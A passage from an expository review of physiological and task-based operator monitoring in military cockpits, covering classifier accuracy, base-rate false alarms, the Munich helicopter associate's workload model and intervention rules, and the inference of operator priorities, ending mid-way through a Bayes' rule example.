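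Researchers call this a problem of specificity. A signal is sensitive if it changes when the operator's state changes, and specific if it changes for only one reason. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory says that decades of work have established the sensitivity of these measures but not their specificity. The same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise, a successful effort to cope or a sensor fault. Vogl proposes a chain of checks between sensor and action.

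The confusion matters because these states need different responses. An overloaded pilot needs less to do, a bored one may need more, and one who is working hard but coping should probably be left alone. A rise in the same EEG band can lead to opposite responses. Aricò and colleagues treated a rise in frontal theta as a sign of high workload, whereas Pope's formula counts theta against engagement because it also rises when people become drowsy. Suppose an operator's beta, alpha and theta powers are all 6, giving an engagement index of 0.5. Hard work then raises theta to 9 and lowers alpha to 5. The index falls to 6/14, or about 0.43, and a negative-feedback loop would give more manual work to an operator who already had too much. These numbers are invented and real recordings may differ, but nothing in the formula prevents this mistake.

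Adding sensors helps only if their errors don't all have the same cause. When a pilot turns sharply to look behind the aircraft, the movement can disturb the EEG electrodes, raise the heart rate and move the eyes out of the eye tracker's view. A program that treated these three changes as independent evidence would assign a high probability to an overload that wasn't happening. Vogl warns against treating such agreement as confirmation.

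Context can remove some of the ambiguity. A high heart rate is less surprising during a landing than on a quiet transit, and a program that knows the phase of flight can allow for this. But an unusual reading still shows only that something about the operator has changed. Vogl therefore suggests that a machine could sometimes predict the outcome directly, such as whether the pilot is about to drift off course, without classifying the pilot's mental state. That would avoid a dispute over whether the pilot is tired or overloaded, but the designer would lose a clue about which kind of help to give.

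### Other people, days and tasks

The drop from 91% to 83% in the drone experiment is fairly small. In an EEG study by Wang and colleagues, included in a review by Kostenko and colleagues, a neural network distinguished three workload levels with 80% accuracy when trained and tested on the same person, but only 58% across people. Guessing would give about 33%. Another study in the review used heart, breathing and eye measures and found almost no drop, from 91% to 89%. Transfer between people is possible, but a designer cannot assume it. People differ in brain anatomy and normal heart rate, and adjusting for each person's resting level removes only part of the difference.

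Training a classifier for each operator avoids that problem, but an operator's signals also change over time. A classifier trained on Monday may be less accurate on Thursday if the operator has slept badly, the electrodes sit slightly differently or practice has made the work easier. The system could keep updating its baseline for the operator, but Vogl points out that a gradual build-up of fatigue might then become part of the baseline and go undetected.

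*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment with a trainer that adjusted its difficulty to the pilot's EEG. The researchers had trained its classifier on different people doing a different task. Those six novice pilots changed speed in a simulated PC-7, a propeller-driven training aircraft, and in half the trials they also did a memory task with sounds to raise their workload. The classifier distinguished the harder trials from the easier ones 78% of the time.

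Fifteen Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots, half of them with 35 flying hours or fewer, then used the trainer in virtual reality. Each flew five two-minute trials with the adaptive system and five in a fixed order from easy to hard. The five difficulty levels ranged from clear weather to heavy fog with a sloping bank of cloud that looked like the horizon. The adaptive system started at level three and moved down a level after each trial the classifier labelled as high workload and up a level after each it labelled as low.

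Van Weelden and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in flying accuracy, workload or engagement. For five of the fifteen pilots, the classifier gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the difficulty, so the system was effectively another fixed sequence. A pilot always labelled as having low workload would have flown levels three, four, five, five and five, and one always labelled as having high workload would have flown levels three, two, one, one and one.

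The classifier was trained on data from different people, and its training may also have been too narrow. In the training data, high workload coincided with listening to sounds and doing two tasks at once, while the new trials raised workload by making it harder to see. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been detecting the sounds or the double task rather than workload in general.

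Even with a perfect classifier, the trainer could not have kept a pilot at a suitable level in the middle of the range, because its rule used only "high" and "low" and had no way to register that a trial was about right. Ten minutes of flying was also very little time for better training to show a benefit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using this classifier in this way, but weak evidence about adaptive training in general.

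None of the fifteen pilots realised that one version had been adapting to them. After the researchers explained the difference, ten preferred the adaptive version. One pilot liked being unable to predict what would come next, but a random order could have had the same effect without an EEG cap.

### Why most alarms can be false

Laboratory experiments usually contain about as much hard work as easy work. An operator on a real mission may be overloaded only occasionally, which makes an alarm much less useful.

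Suppose a monitor has 85% sensitivity, so it detects 85% of the minutes in which the operator is overloaded. It also has 85% specificity, here meaning that it correctly stays silent in 85% of the other minutes. The operator is overloaded 5% of the time. Over 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not overloaded | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
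| Total | 370 | 1,630 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 370 alarms, about 23%, are correct. The operator would get a false alarm roughly every seven minutes and would still get no help in 15 of the 100 minutes of overload. For half the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to rise to about 95.5%.

The classifier from the drone experiment would do worse with people it had not seen. If it detected 95% of overloaded minutes and correctly classified 54% of the other minutes, about one alarm in ten would be correct. The illustration of friendly aircraft and Patriot alerts uses the same calculation.

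A designer can raise the share of correct alarms by limiting when the monitor may act. Suppose a second program, which predicts workload from the crew's tasks, picks out periods in which the operator is overloaded 30% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 71% of the monitor's alarms in those periods would be correct. But the monitor would then miss any overload that the task list did not predict, such as when a sick pilot flies an easy route, and detecting such overload is a large part of the reason for measuring the body.

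Averaging over a longer period also reduces false alarms but delays the result. Thirty seconds suited the controllers in Toulouse, but the Patriot crew had only one minute to decide about the Tornado.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine does next. Highlighting an aircraft for a few seconds is almost harmless, but taking over the controls from a pilot who was coping could cause the confusion the system was meant to prevent. Even a mild intervention adds work for the operator if it keeps switching on and off.

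Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013) compared physiological triggers with triggers based on how well people were performing. Vogl reports that heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, and that the benefits differed from task to task. The heart monitor might have been detecting strain before performance suffered, or reacting to things that did not matter. The number of switches isn't enough to tell which, so a designer would have to show that the additional switches improved the work.

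A practical advantage of performance triggers is that the machine can offer help without knowing whether the operator is overloaded, tired or distracted. If a drone operator has left six messages unanswered, for example, it can offer to handle some of them. These triggers work less well for a missile crew waiting hours for an alert, because there is almost no performance to measure.

### Predicting awareness

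Workload is a poor indicator of whether an operator understands what is happening. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to estimate this understanding directly. Thirty-one people operated a simplified aircraft simulation for 24 minutes while wearing six kinds of sensor. Two measured brain activity, and the others measured eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation stopped and the screen went blank twelve times. Participants then answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six each on perception, understanding and prediction. For example, they might be asked whether a pump was on, whether the fuel in a tank was rising, and whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds.

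Smith and colleagues scored their models with Q², a measure based on squared prediction errors. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The first set of models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for understanding, 0.26 for prediction and 0.36 for the total. When they built a separate model for each sensor and combined the results, the scores rose to 0.29 for understanding and 0.41 for the total. A model using only EEG and eye tracking scored 0.48 for the total.

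Models trained on shuffled answers did worse than guessing the average, so the sensor data probably contained some information about awareness. But a Q² of 0.36 means the typical error was only about a fifth smaller than from guessing the average. Smith and colleagues accept that the signals may not yet be useful for live intervention.

Their test was also easier than an operational one, because data from every participant appeared in both the training and test sets. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising participants who generally scored high or low. The researchers also averaged each awareness score with the ones before and after it, so scores in the test set could share data with scores in the training set. A test on new people would show how well the model works without this overlap.

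Jei and colleagues' program used an eye tracker only to detect changes the commander had missed on the map, not to estimate the commander's awareness as a whole. The commander supervised three computer-simulated drone operators and had to decide what the convoy should do after each interruption. Sometimes only one action was possible, such as stopping before a threatened area. At other times the commander could choose among several, such as stopping, requesting a surveillance aircraft or taking a safer route, and one was clearly best. Commanders did better with the cues than without them.

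A commander's failure to look at something is a much less ambiguous trigger than a fast heartbeat, and it has a specific remedy, which is to make the missed item stand out. The program also showed no cue if the commander was already looking at the right place. Its main limitation was that the tracker faced only one of four large displays, so it could not follow what the commander was learning from the other three.

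### Showing the estimate to the crew

The machine could also display its estimate and let the operators decide how to respond. They often know things that sensors cannot show, such as whether a colleague is frightened, ill or just concentrating. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested this approach for two-pilot crews in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing*. Pilots may be reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, particularly to a senior colleague, and a busy pilot may not notice that the other is struggling. A display could bring the problem to the crew's attention without either pilot having to complain or accuse the other.

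The Crew Workload Manager showed whether each pilot's workload was low, medium or high, and graphed the last five minutes. If one pilot's workload was high and the other's was low, a message reported the imbalance, and the pilots decided whether to move a task. The display resembled the four buttons in the Army's helicopter, but it showed the pilots' state rather than their intent.

Six men tried the display in an Airbus A320 simulator, each paired with a member of the research team whom he believed to be another participant. Each pair shared five simple tasks, but only answering the radio could be passed from one person to the other. The researchers varied the pace of the tasks so that one person regularly had too much to do.

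With the display, the crews' average time out of balance fell from 190 seconds to 125 in one arrangement of tasks and from 212 to 161 in the other. Appropriate offers and requests for help rose from 2.2 to 3.7 per trial. Inappropriate ones rose from 0.9 to 1.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Dorneich and colleagues call it significant at one point in their discussion. Performance on the five tasks did not change. The researchers had not expected an immediate improvement, and argue that better balance might reduce errors and fatigue over a longer period.

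Practice may explain part of the result, since everybody used the display in the later trials. An hour's training beforehand was meant to limit this. The display was also nearly always right, which no real monitor would be, because it took its workload levels from the script that controlled the tasks, not from sensors. Participants said they trusted it, though they occasionally noticed that it showed high workload when they felt only moderately busy.

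With a monitor like the one in the base-rate example, most reports of high workload would be wrong. A pilot who feels fine can dismiss a false report about himself in a second, which is much safer than having the machine take a task away. But the other pilot can't feel whether the report is true and may have to ask. A question every seven minutes would soon become a nuisance, and if the crew learned to ignore the display, it would stop helping with real overloads.

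Leaving the decision to the crew also requires somebody with attention to spare. The participants in the simulator hardly used the written warnings because the graph gave them the same information, but they had time to look at the graph. On the Vincennes, the adviser did not look at an altitude already shown on his console. A second pilot with little to do might notice the display and step in. A pilot flying alone would have to read it while overloaded, and it would not help him if he had lost consciousness.

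## The Munich helicopter associate: predicting overload from tasks

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, built an associate system that forecasts when a helicopter crew will have too much to do. It estimates workload from the tasks the pilots are doing and those they will soon have to do, so it needs no EEG cap or heart monitor. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had also tracked tasks, but its 1998 simulation did not include the division of work between crew and computer. The Munich system could take work away from the pilots, and military pilots tried it in a simulator.

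*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a transport helicopter whose commander also directs several drones that scout the route ahead. The drones can carry out an order such as reconnoitring a stretch of the route without detailed instructions, but the commander still has to assign them, follow what they find and adjust the mission. This leaves the commander less attention for the helicopter, so the pilot flying takes on more of the work of running it.

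### Rules of restraint

The associate follows rules that Onken and Schulte published in 2010. The basic rule is to let the crew do their job for as long as possible without intervening. Three further rules set out when the machine may do more:

1. If the crew's attention is not on the objectively most important task, direct it there.
2. If the crew are still overloaded, change the situation into one they can handle.
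3. If a person is in principle unable to do the task and failure would cost too much, take the task over as a last resort.

Honecker and Schulte (2017) explain this restraint in *Kognitive und Workload-adaptive Unterstützung von Hubschrauberpiloten in Multi-UAV Missionen*. Every intervention gives the pilot another thing to deal with and forces a context switch. Frequent interventions can also erode situation awareness. A crew whose helicopter regularly finishes their checklists may stop keeping track of how its systems are set.

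The word "objectively" implies that the machine has considerable authority. An autopilot flies to whatever destination the pilot enters, even a wrong one. The associate instead receives the mission's objective over a data link and pursues it on its own initiative, so its assessment of what the pilots should be doing can differ from theirs.

### Plan, activity, demand and habits

Brand and Schulte argue that to give the right help, a machine must identify which tasks are causing high workload, not just detect that workload is high. They therefore describe workload with four components, all of which draw on a stored model of the crew's tasks.

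The **plan** is the sequence of tasks that will achieve the mission's objective. The pilots and a planning program draw it up together, and either can propose changes. The associate breaks each large task, such as entering the operating area, into small ones and places them on a timeline. Checking the altimeter's pressure setting, for example, takes one to three seconds in the model.

The **activity** is the set of tasks a pilot is actually doing at a given moment. *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung* (Honecker, 2021) describes how the software infers it from button presses, touchscreens, flight controls, gaze and speech. The model contains 252 tasks. The software can recognise 90 of them, with about ten pieces of evidence for each, and uses the rest to organise the model and plan the mission. A button press is usually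 strong evidence and a glance is weaker, but a glance may be the only evidence of a purely mental task such as monitoring the engines.

Each piece of evidence produces three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the pilot is doing the task, doubt that they are, and ignorance. Suppose a glance at the engine page gives a belief of 0.5 that the pilot is checking the engines and an ignorance of 0.5. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises the belief to 0.75. If the second piece is instead equally strong evidence against the task, belief, doubt and ignorance each become one third. The associate can therefore distinguish conflicting or missing evidence from good evidence that the pilot is doing something else. It includes a task in the activity once belief exceeds 0.5. Evidence gradually loses weight as it ages.

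The **demand on mental resources** is what the activity requires of the pilot, and the associate calculates it from values stored with each task. The **behaviour patterns** are the pilot's usual ways of working. Honecker and Schulte explain that highly trained operators repeat the same patterns under moderate workload and may depart from them as they approach overload. Such a departure could reveal strain that is not apparent from the task list. However, Brand and Schulte do not list a change in the pilot's habits among the triggers for help.

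### Calculating workload

The calculation uses multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed to predict how much two tasks done at once will interfere with each other. The theory divides a person's mental capacity into several resources. Most people can steer a car while listening to the news, but not while reading it, because steering and reading both need the eyes.

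The Munich model has eight channels. Six cover seeing, hearing and thinking, each divided into spatial and verbal information. The other two are responses by hand and by voice. Every task has a demand vector, a list of eight numbers between 0 and 1, one for each channel. A 1 means that any further demand on that channel would overload the pilot. The altimeter check, for instance, scores 0.2 for spatial vision, 0.4 for verbal vision, 0.2 for spatial thinking, 0.6 for verbal thinking and 0 for the rest.

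Wickens's conflict matrix gives a value for how strongly each pair of channels interferes, from 0.2 up to 1.0 for two tasks that both need the voice. Honecker combines the matrix with the demand vectors like this:

W = the largest value, over all channels r, of Σₜ d(r,t) / (1 − k(r,t))

k(r,t) = Σₛ Σⱼ C(r,j) × d(j,s) / 4.175, where s covers every task except t

Here d(r,t) is the demand that task t places on channel r, and C(r,j) is the matrix's value for channels r and j. The term k is the share of capacity that task t loses through conflict with the other tasks. Honecker divides by 4.175, the average of the matrix's row totals, because k would otherwise be too large to use. The formula adds up the tasks on each channel and takes the highest total as the pilot's workload, since spare capacity for hearing can't make up for overloaded vision. A workload above 1 means overload.

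The demands in this example are invented. A pilot flying low by hand also has to either find a threat on the map or listen to a radio report.

| Channel | Flying low | Finding a threat on the map | Listening to a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial vision | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Verbal hearing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Spatial thinking | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Verbal thinking | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Response by hand | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

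When the pilot flies and searches the map, spatial vision is the busiest channel:

1. The map search takes (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 4.175, or about 0.125, of the capacity for flying. Flying then counts as 0.5 / 0.875, or 0.57.
2. Flying takes (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) / 4.175, or about 0.134, of the capacity for the map search. The search counts as 0.3 / 0.866, or 0.35.
3. The sum is 0.92, so the pilot is close to overload.

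Flying while listening to the report gives only 0.54, although listening to the report and searching the map have the same total demand. Counting tasks would not show this difference.

The result is also sensitive to the numbers in the vectors. If the map search needed 0.4 of spatial vision instead of 0.3, the total would be 1.05 and the associate would classify the pilot as overloaded. In the real model, two scientists estimated the demands and averaged their answers when they disagreed. Honecker writes that experiments with experienced pilots would have been a better source.

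The software also multiplies each demand by how strongly the evidence indicates that the pilot is doing the task. Honecker chose this so that the associate would not intervene on speculation. But the formula underestimates workload when the evidence is weak, as it often is when a pilot is thinking hard without touching anything.

### How well the theory predicts interference

Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*, tested a simpler version of the model on 25 people in a driving simulator. The drivers read back phone numbers they saw on a display or heard through the speakers. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in how much driving slowed their answers and 98% of the variation in how much the phone task slowed their reactions to hazards, though the second figure comes from only three data points.

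For lane keeping, the model accounted for just 2%. Horrey and Wickens conclude that the drivers prioritized steering and let their performance on other tasks decline. A helicopter pilot may do the same, so the associate cannot determine from a forecast of overload which task the pilot will neglect.

Horrey and Wickens also say that their model gives only relative predictions. It can rank one pair of tasks as harder to combine than another, but it doesn't define the point at which a person becomes overloaded. Honecker added this threshold by rescaling the demands, and the associate's decisions depend on it. He says the formula is not fully satisfactory mathematically but is plausible in practice as a rough estimate and a trigger.

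More recent evidence supports including conflict between channels. In *A computational multiple resource theory approach* (2025), 39 people tracked a moving target and did a task with digits in virtual reality. The model fitted their performance better when it included conflict as well as demand, and better still with a penalty for the visual angle between the tasks. Honecker's formula has no such penalty, although a commander may have to look back and forth between screens.

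Honecker compared his software's output with experts' records of what pilots were doing. Over a few hundred milliseconds, the two differed widely in tasks and mental resources. The estimates became plausible when he smoothed them over longer periods. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting a busy stretch of the mission than to detecting the moment a pilot reaches for a switch.

### One intervention from trigger to response

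Three things can trigger an intervention. The first is a neglected task, which the crew have not done by the time the plan required. The second is a predicted workload peak, where overlapping tasks on the timeline push the workload estimate above a threshold. The third is a critical event that the associate can't forecast, such as a system failure or a new threat to a drone.

During one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot had to exceed the normal limit for continuous power and fly south-west before turning sharply north. The after-takeoff checklist was urgent because completing it activated the electronic warfare system, which helps protect the helicopter from enemy weapons.

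Two of the checklist's three steps remained undone. The landing lights were already off, because the pilot had landed without them. Meanwhile, the pilot was flying the takeoff and looking for the helicopter's position on the map, and both tasks relied heavily on spatial vision. The associate classified this as a workload peak. Its decision process then asks three questions:

1. **Are the crew already working on the problem?** The associate compares the missing steps with the pilot's present activity. Here the activity did not include the checklist.
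2. **Could they handle it along with everything else?** The associate adds the missing tasks to the current ones and recalculates the workload. In this case, the pilot was already at a peak.
3. **Is the risk high or extreme?** The helicopter was close to the enemy and its electronic protection was off.

In this case the associate took over and configured the helicopter automatically. If the pilot had been able to cope, it would only have displayed a message and highlighted the relevant items on the screen. If the pilot had been overloaded but the risk smaller, it would have simplified the work, for example by offering a single button that carried out the solution. When the associate takes over a task, a synthetic voice tells the crew and the display adds the task to a list.

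The pilot gave the intervention 6 out of 7 for being supportive, suited to the situation, well timed and reasonable, and 5 for the clarity of the strategy.

Another pilot confused two modes during the same checklist and switched the landing lights on over ground that might have been hostile. The pilot was busy flying low, so the associate displayed an explanation of the problem and offered to fix it, leaving the decision to the pilot. The pilot accepted with one press of a button on the control stick, and the lights went out.

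In another case, a commander was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to send another drone to scout the next stretch of the route. The associate predicted a workload peak and instructed the planning program to propose the missing task. It then accepted the proposal itself because the task was urgent. The commander rated this intervention as very helpful.

These takeovers go beyond the wording of Onken and Schulte's last rule, which requires that a person be in principle unable to do the task. The pilot could complete a checklist and the commander could assign a drone, but both were too busy at that moment. A looser rule that covers being too busy is more useful in a cockpit, where lack of time is a common reason for not doing a task. It also lets the machine take over based on an estimate built from two scientists' judgements.

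### Pilots in the simulator

Seven military helicopter pilots, with an average of about 3,900 flying hours, took part in the trials. They formed four crews, and one pilot served in two of them. After about two days of training, they spent three days flying six transport missions, which lasted 46 minutes on average. The missions included carrying troops, evacuating the wounded and rescuing people in combat. The researchers filled the missions with sudden threats and changes of objective to provoke mistakes, because trained pilots rarely make any under normal workload.

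Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 of the associate's interventions with the crews. The pilots found 87% of them useful and felt supported in 84%. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93% of cases and the timing appropriate in 78%, but they clearly understood which type of help they were getting in only 78%. The associate took away too much work in 11% of cases and gave too little support in 14%.

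The associate intervened in 37 different kinds of task. According to Brand and Schulte, it corrected many errors and several times prevented the total loss of the helicopter. Once, it extended the landing gear at the last moment before landing. Brand and Schulte do not report how many interventions the associate made in total, how many were of each type or how often it was wrong. Judging by the ratings, the pilots did not find about six of the 45 useful. Occasionally a pilot and the associate started the same task at the same moment, and the pilot then had to spend time working out what had happened.

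The trials had no comparison condition. Brand and Schulte explain that few experts were available, the training took a long time, and missions this complicated never unfold the same way twice. They explored when and why the system intervened rather than testing a hypothesis. The cases show that the whole chain can work, from eye tracker to completed checklist, and that experienced pilots mostly welcomed the result. But without a comparison, we can't tell how many errors the crews would have corrected themselves, or how many a simpler device would have caught. An ordinary landing-gear alarm might have saved the helicopter just as well. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had a stronger test because its crews flew both with and without it.

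Provoking errors makes it easier to observe useful interventions in a short trial. But it also makes the associate look more accurate than it would over months of uneventful flying, when deliberate departures from the plan could easily outnumber mistakes.

### Tasks that the model does not contain

The associate estimates workload only from the tasks in its task model. A pilot who is calming an injured passenger or trying to work out the cause of an odd vibration may have little attention left, but the estimate omits these activities unless a programmer has given them demand vectors. Omitting them could lead the associate to overestimate the pilot's spare capacity and direct the pilot's attention to a minor task.

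The demands are also the same for every pilot, whether novice or expert, rested or exhausted. Honecker's simulation left out the weather and the time of day, though he notes the software could include them. Horrey and Wickens, by contrast, give night driving twice the visual demand of driving on the same road by day.

Sensors on the body could reveal some of these differences, and two later dissertations from the same institute cover related measurements. Mund's *Bewertung psychophysiologischer Mess-Sensoriken als Basis für nutzeradaptive Automation* (2022) assesses psychophysiological sensors as a basis for automation that adapts to its user. Schwerd's *Maschinelle Abschätzung von Situationsbewusstsein zur Umsetzung eines adaptiven Assistenzsystems* (2023) is about estimating a pilot's situation awareness by machine, the problem behind the cockpit alerts he tested with Schulte.

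### When the crew have changed the plan

A task counts as neglected only in relation to a plan. The planning program can adjust the plan when the threat changes, but only if it receives the change as data. If headquarters radios the crew to abandon a pickup, the old tasks stay on the timeline until somebody updates the plan, and the associate may treat them as neglected even though the crew is acting correctly.

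The danger is greatest in an emergency, when updating a computer is a low priority. A crew might see gunfire near their landing zone and decide at the last second to fly on without landing. If the associate's plan still includes a landing, it could calculate that the landing checks are overdue, the pilots are overloaded and the risk is high. It might then extend the landing gear while the pilots are trying to escape. A designer could prevent this particular mistake by making the software check whether the helicopter is still descending towards the landing zone, but would have to foresee each such change of plan.

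The American associate's Crew Intent Estimator could also misread a departure from the plan, but it at least allowed for the crew having changed their goal.

### Forgotten or left undone on purpose

Honecker and Schulte note that a departure from the plan may be deliberate or a mistake, and they cite a 1994 method by Wittig for recognising a pilot's intention. The three questions in Brand and Schulte's decision process cover what the crew are doing, whether they could do more and how bad the consequences might be, but not whether the pilot meant to skip the task.

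Crew members can omit the same task because they forgot it or because they chose to wait. The commander who did not send a drone ahead had forgotten, but another commander might hold the drone back because it would reveal the helicopter's route. A pilot might postpone a checklist for ten seconds to get behind a ridge first. In both cases the answers to the three questions could be the same as if the person had forgotten, and the associate would be allowed to take over if the risk was high.

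The crew can correct this when the system's response is mild. A pilot who has skipped a step on purpose can ignore a message or decline to press the button, and loses only a moment's attention. A takeover removes that choice, and under the rules, the system takes over only when the pilot is busiest and has the least time to reverse it. Some takeovers are also harder to reverse than others. A pilot can switch the lights back on, but can't hide a drone again once the enemy has seen it.

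Brand and Schulte recommend that the system announce its division of the work in advance, to make the associate more transparent. This might also stop the pilot and the machine from starting the same task together. If the pilot could object to the announced division, it would also help with deliberate omissions. But if an overloaded pilot did not reply, the associate would still have no way to distinguish agreement from not having heard.

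## Inferring goals, priorities and beliefs from what people do

A commander in the Munich helicopter who holds a drone back may be acting on a priority, such as staying hidden, or on a new goal that makes scouting the route unnecessary. The commander may also wrongly believe another drone has already scouted the route, and would then need a correction. Researchers have tried to infer priorities, goals and beliefs from behaviour, mostly in separate projects with different methods.

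### What the operator wants and how

Michael Schneider, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, studied operators' priorities for his doctorate at the Air Force Institute of Technology. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) separates what operators want done from how they want it done. His survey of earlier systems that estimate intent has 21 entries, 19 of which infer the "what". He proposes that drone operators keep giving the machine its tasks explicitly, and that the machine estimate only the "how". For example, an autopilot ordered to fly to a target can hurry there or save fuel for a long watch on arrival.

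One of the estimate's two parts is a hierarchy of quality goals, a ranked list of the qualities the operator wants in the work. Designers and operators agree on the goals in advance, and only their order changes during a mission. The nine goals in Schneider's study included staying in the area as long as possible, reaching a target on time, searching effectively and maximising "custody", which means keeping track of a target. Some of these conflict, because an aircraft that must arrive on time or manoeuvre hard burns more fuel and so cannot stay as long.

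A useful quality goal must affect something the software can choose, and operators must be able to understand it and distinguish it from the others. It must also be acceptable to sacrifice the goal when another matters more. "Operate safely" doesn't meet the last requirement, since nobody wants an aircraft that sacrifices safety for other goals. Schneider splits it in two. "Avoid operation outside normal range" can be a quality goal, because a pilot may sometimes accept extra strain on the engine. "Do not operate above critical thresholds" belongs in the second part of the estimate, the constraint list.

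A constraint's status is normal when it isn't affecting the machine's behaviour, enforced when it is, and overridden when the operator has told the machine to ignore it. Operators can override soft constraints but not hard ones. A minimum safe altitude has to be soft, because the aircraft must go below it to land.

A separate program, the intent agent, would rank the quality goals and send the ranking to the autopilot, the route planner and every other automated function, so that they all worked from the same priorities. In Schneider's view, earlier associate systems kept intent inside their own structures, where other programs could not use it. The operator could see and correct the intent agent's ranking, much as the Army's helicopter crews could correct the displayed tasks with four buttons.

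Schneider assumes a trained and motivated operator who is properly in control. The intent agent reproduces the operator's priorities whether or not they suit the situation. If an exhausted operator put speed above everything else, every function on the aircraft would help carry out that poor judgement. The design therefore needs a separate check on the operator's state.

### Seven drone operators rank their goals

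Schneider tested the quality goals with four pilots and three sensor operators from a Michigan Air National Guard squadron. They averaged 1,489 flying hours on remotely piloted aircraft. Each flew three simulated missions, and the experimenters paused each mission five to seven times to ask them to rank the nine goals.

Schneider designed disturbances in the missions to change the operators' priorities. One mission began with the operator watching a compound. A new airspace restriction then threatened the aircraft's route, an important suspect left by car, and the operator received an order to strike. Another mission began with a generator failure and a search for targets, and ended with a search for the pilot of a lost aircraft.

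He measured the difference between two rankings with a score called divergence. For nine goals, the formula is:

D = 2 × Σ|a − b| / 80

a and b are a goal's positions in the two rankings, and Σ adds the differences over all nine goals. D is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. Swapping two neighbouring goals moves each by one position and gives a D of 4/80, or 0.05. Swapping the first and last goals moves each by eight positions and gives a D of 32/80, or 0.4. The average D between two random rankings is about 0.67.

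The operators' priorities changed during missions. Within a single mission, an operator's two most different rankings generally diverged by more than 0.4. Some of this was probably noise, because operators were told to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. Randomly shuffling four irrelevant goals would add 0.125 to the divergence on average. Having operators rank the goals twice in an unchanged situation would show how large the noise is.

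Schneider also asked whether trained operators have similar priorities in the same situation, because one model could then serve them all. They agreed more than chance would predict at 17 of the 19 points he compared, but at 12 of the 19 the typical difference between operators was significantly greater than 0.4. When he left out the most unusual operator in each mission, only four points remained above that level. However, removing the people who disagree improves agreement in any group. Schneider describes their perspective as different, not wrong, and a squadron's machines would have to work with them too.

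### Predicting the ranking

Schneider then trained software to predict the rankings from data about the mission, a task that computer scientists call label ranking. His program was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It worked as follows:

1. Every four seconds, it described the situation with up to 113 numbers and categories. These covered the aircraft, its sensors, the weather, nearby restricted airspace and what the operator was doing with the controls.
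2. Each of 25 trees asked a short series of yes-or-no questions about this description, such as whether the nearest restriction was closer than a certain distance.
3. The answers led to a group of similar moments in the training data, together with the rankings that operators had given for them.
4. The program combined those rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each goal points for its position in every ranking. It then combined the results from the trees in the same way.

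The program learned from 16 of the 21 missions flown, and Schneider tested it on the other five. Near the times when operators ranked the goals, the median divergence between prediction and ranking was 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the version. The predictions were better than random guessing and differed from the operators' rankings about as much as the operators differed from one another.

The best version also received the operator's identity and top priority. Schneider compared the errors in its estimates over whole missions with the middle half of the differences between operators in the same situation. About 41% of the errors were below that range, 43% were within it and 16% were above it. This version had an advantage because the top priority gave it one of the nine positions.

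A random ranking is an easy baseline to beat. Operators nearly always ranked custody highly, so a program that gave everyone the same average ranking might also do fairly well. Beating that fixed ranking would be better evidence that the forest's rankings depended on the situation.

The forest may also have learned the mission scripts, because every test mission followed one of three scripts that were also in the training data. All missions started with full tanks and burned fuel at a nearly constant rate, so the fuel level indicated how much time had passed. Fuel level and the time remaining until a fuel limit were among the five inputs that the best version used most often. Real missions follow no script, so elapsed time would be much less informative about the operator's priorities.

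The program also missed some important changes. When the generator failed, the program's error jumped and stayed high, even though its data fully recorded the failure. Later in the same mission, the error took about five minutes to fall from 0.45 to 0.2. That delay may be acceptable on a long surveillance flight, but it would be too long for a missile crew with one minute to decide.

The study shows that software can estimate priorities with moderate accuracy in familiar missions. No autopilot or route planner used the predictions in the study, and the benefit to a crew is still untested.

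### Weighing goals with Bayes' rule

Schneider's design relies on the operator to state the task. A pilot who suddenly turns off course may have no time to do so, and the machine then has to infer the goal as well. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did this by matching actions to stored templates. Bayes' rule also takes into account how common each goal is and how strongly each action points to it:

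P(goal | actions) = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / S

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the machine has observed anything. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would take the observed actions. S is the sum of prior times likelihood over every goal on the list, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. After the machine observes the actions, the probability of each goal is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

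Suppose a patrol aircraft is near the end of its mission. The machine assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to the pilot intending to return to base and 0.3 to the pilot intending to investigate a radar contact. A pilot returning to base would turn towards the contact with probability 0.2, and one investigating it would turn towards it with probability 0.8. The pilot turns towards the contact twice.

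| | Returning to base | Investigating the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of each turn | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability after one turn | 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63 |
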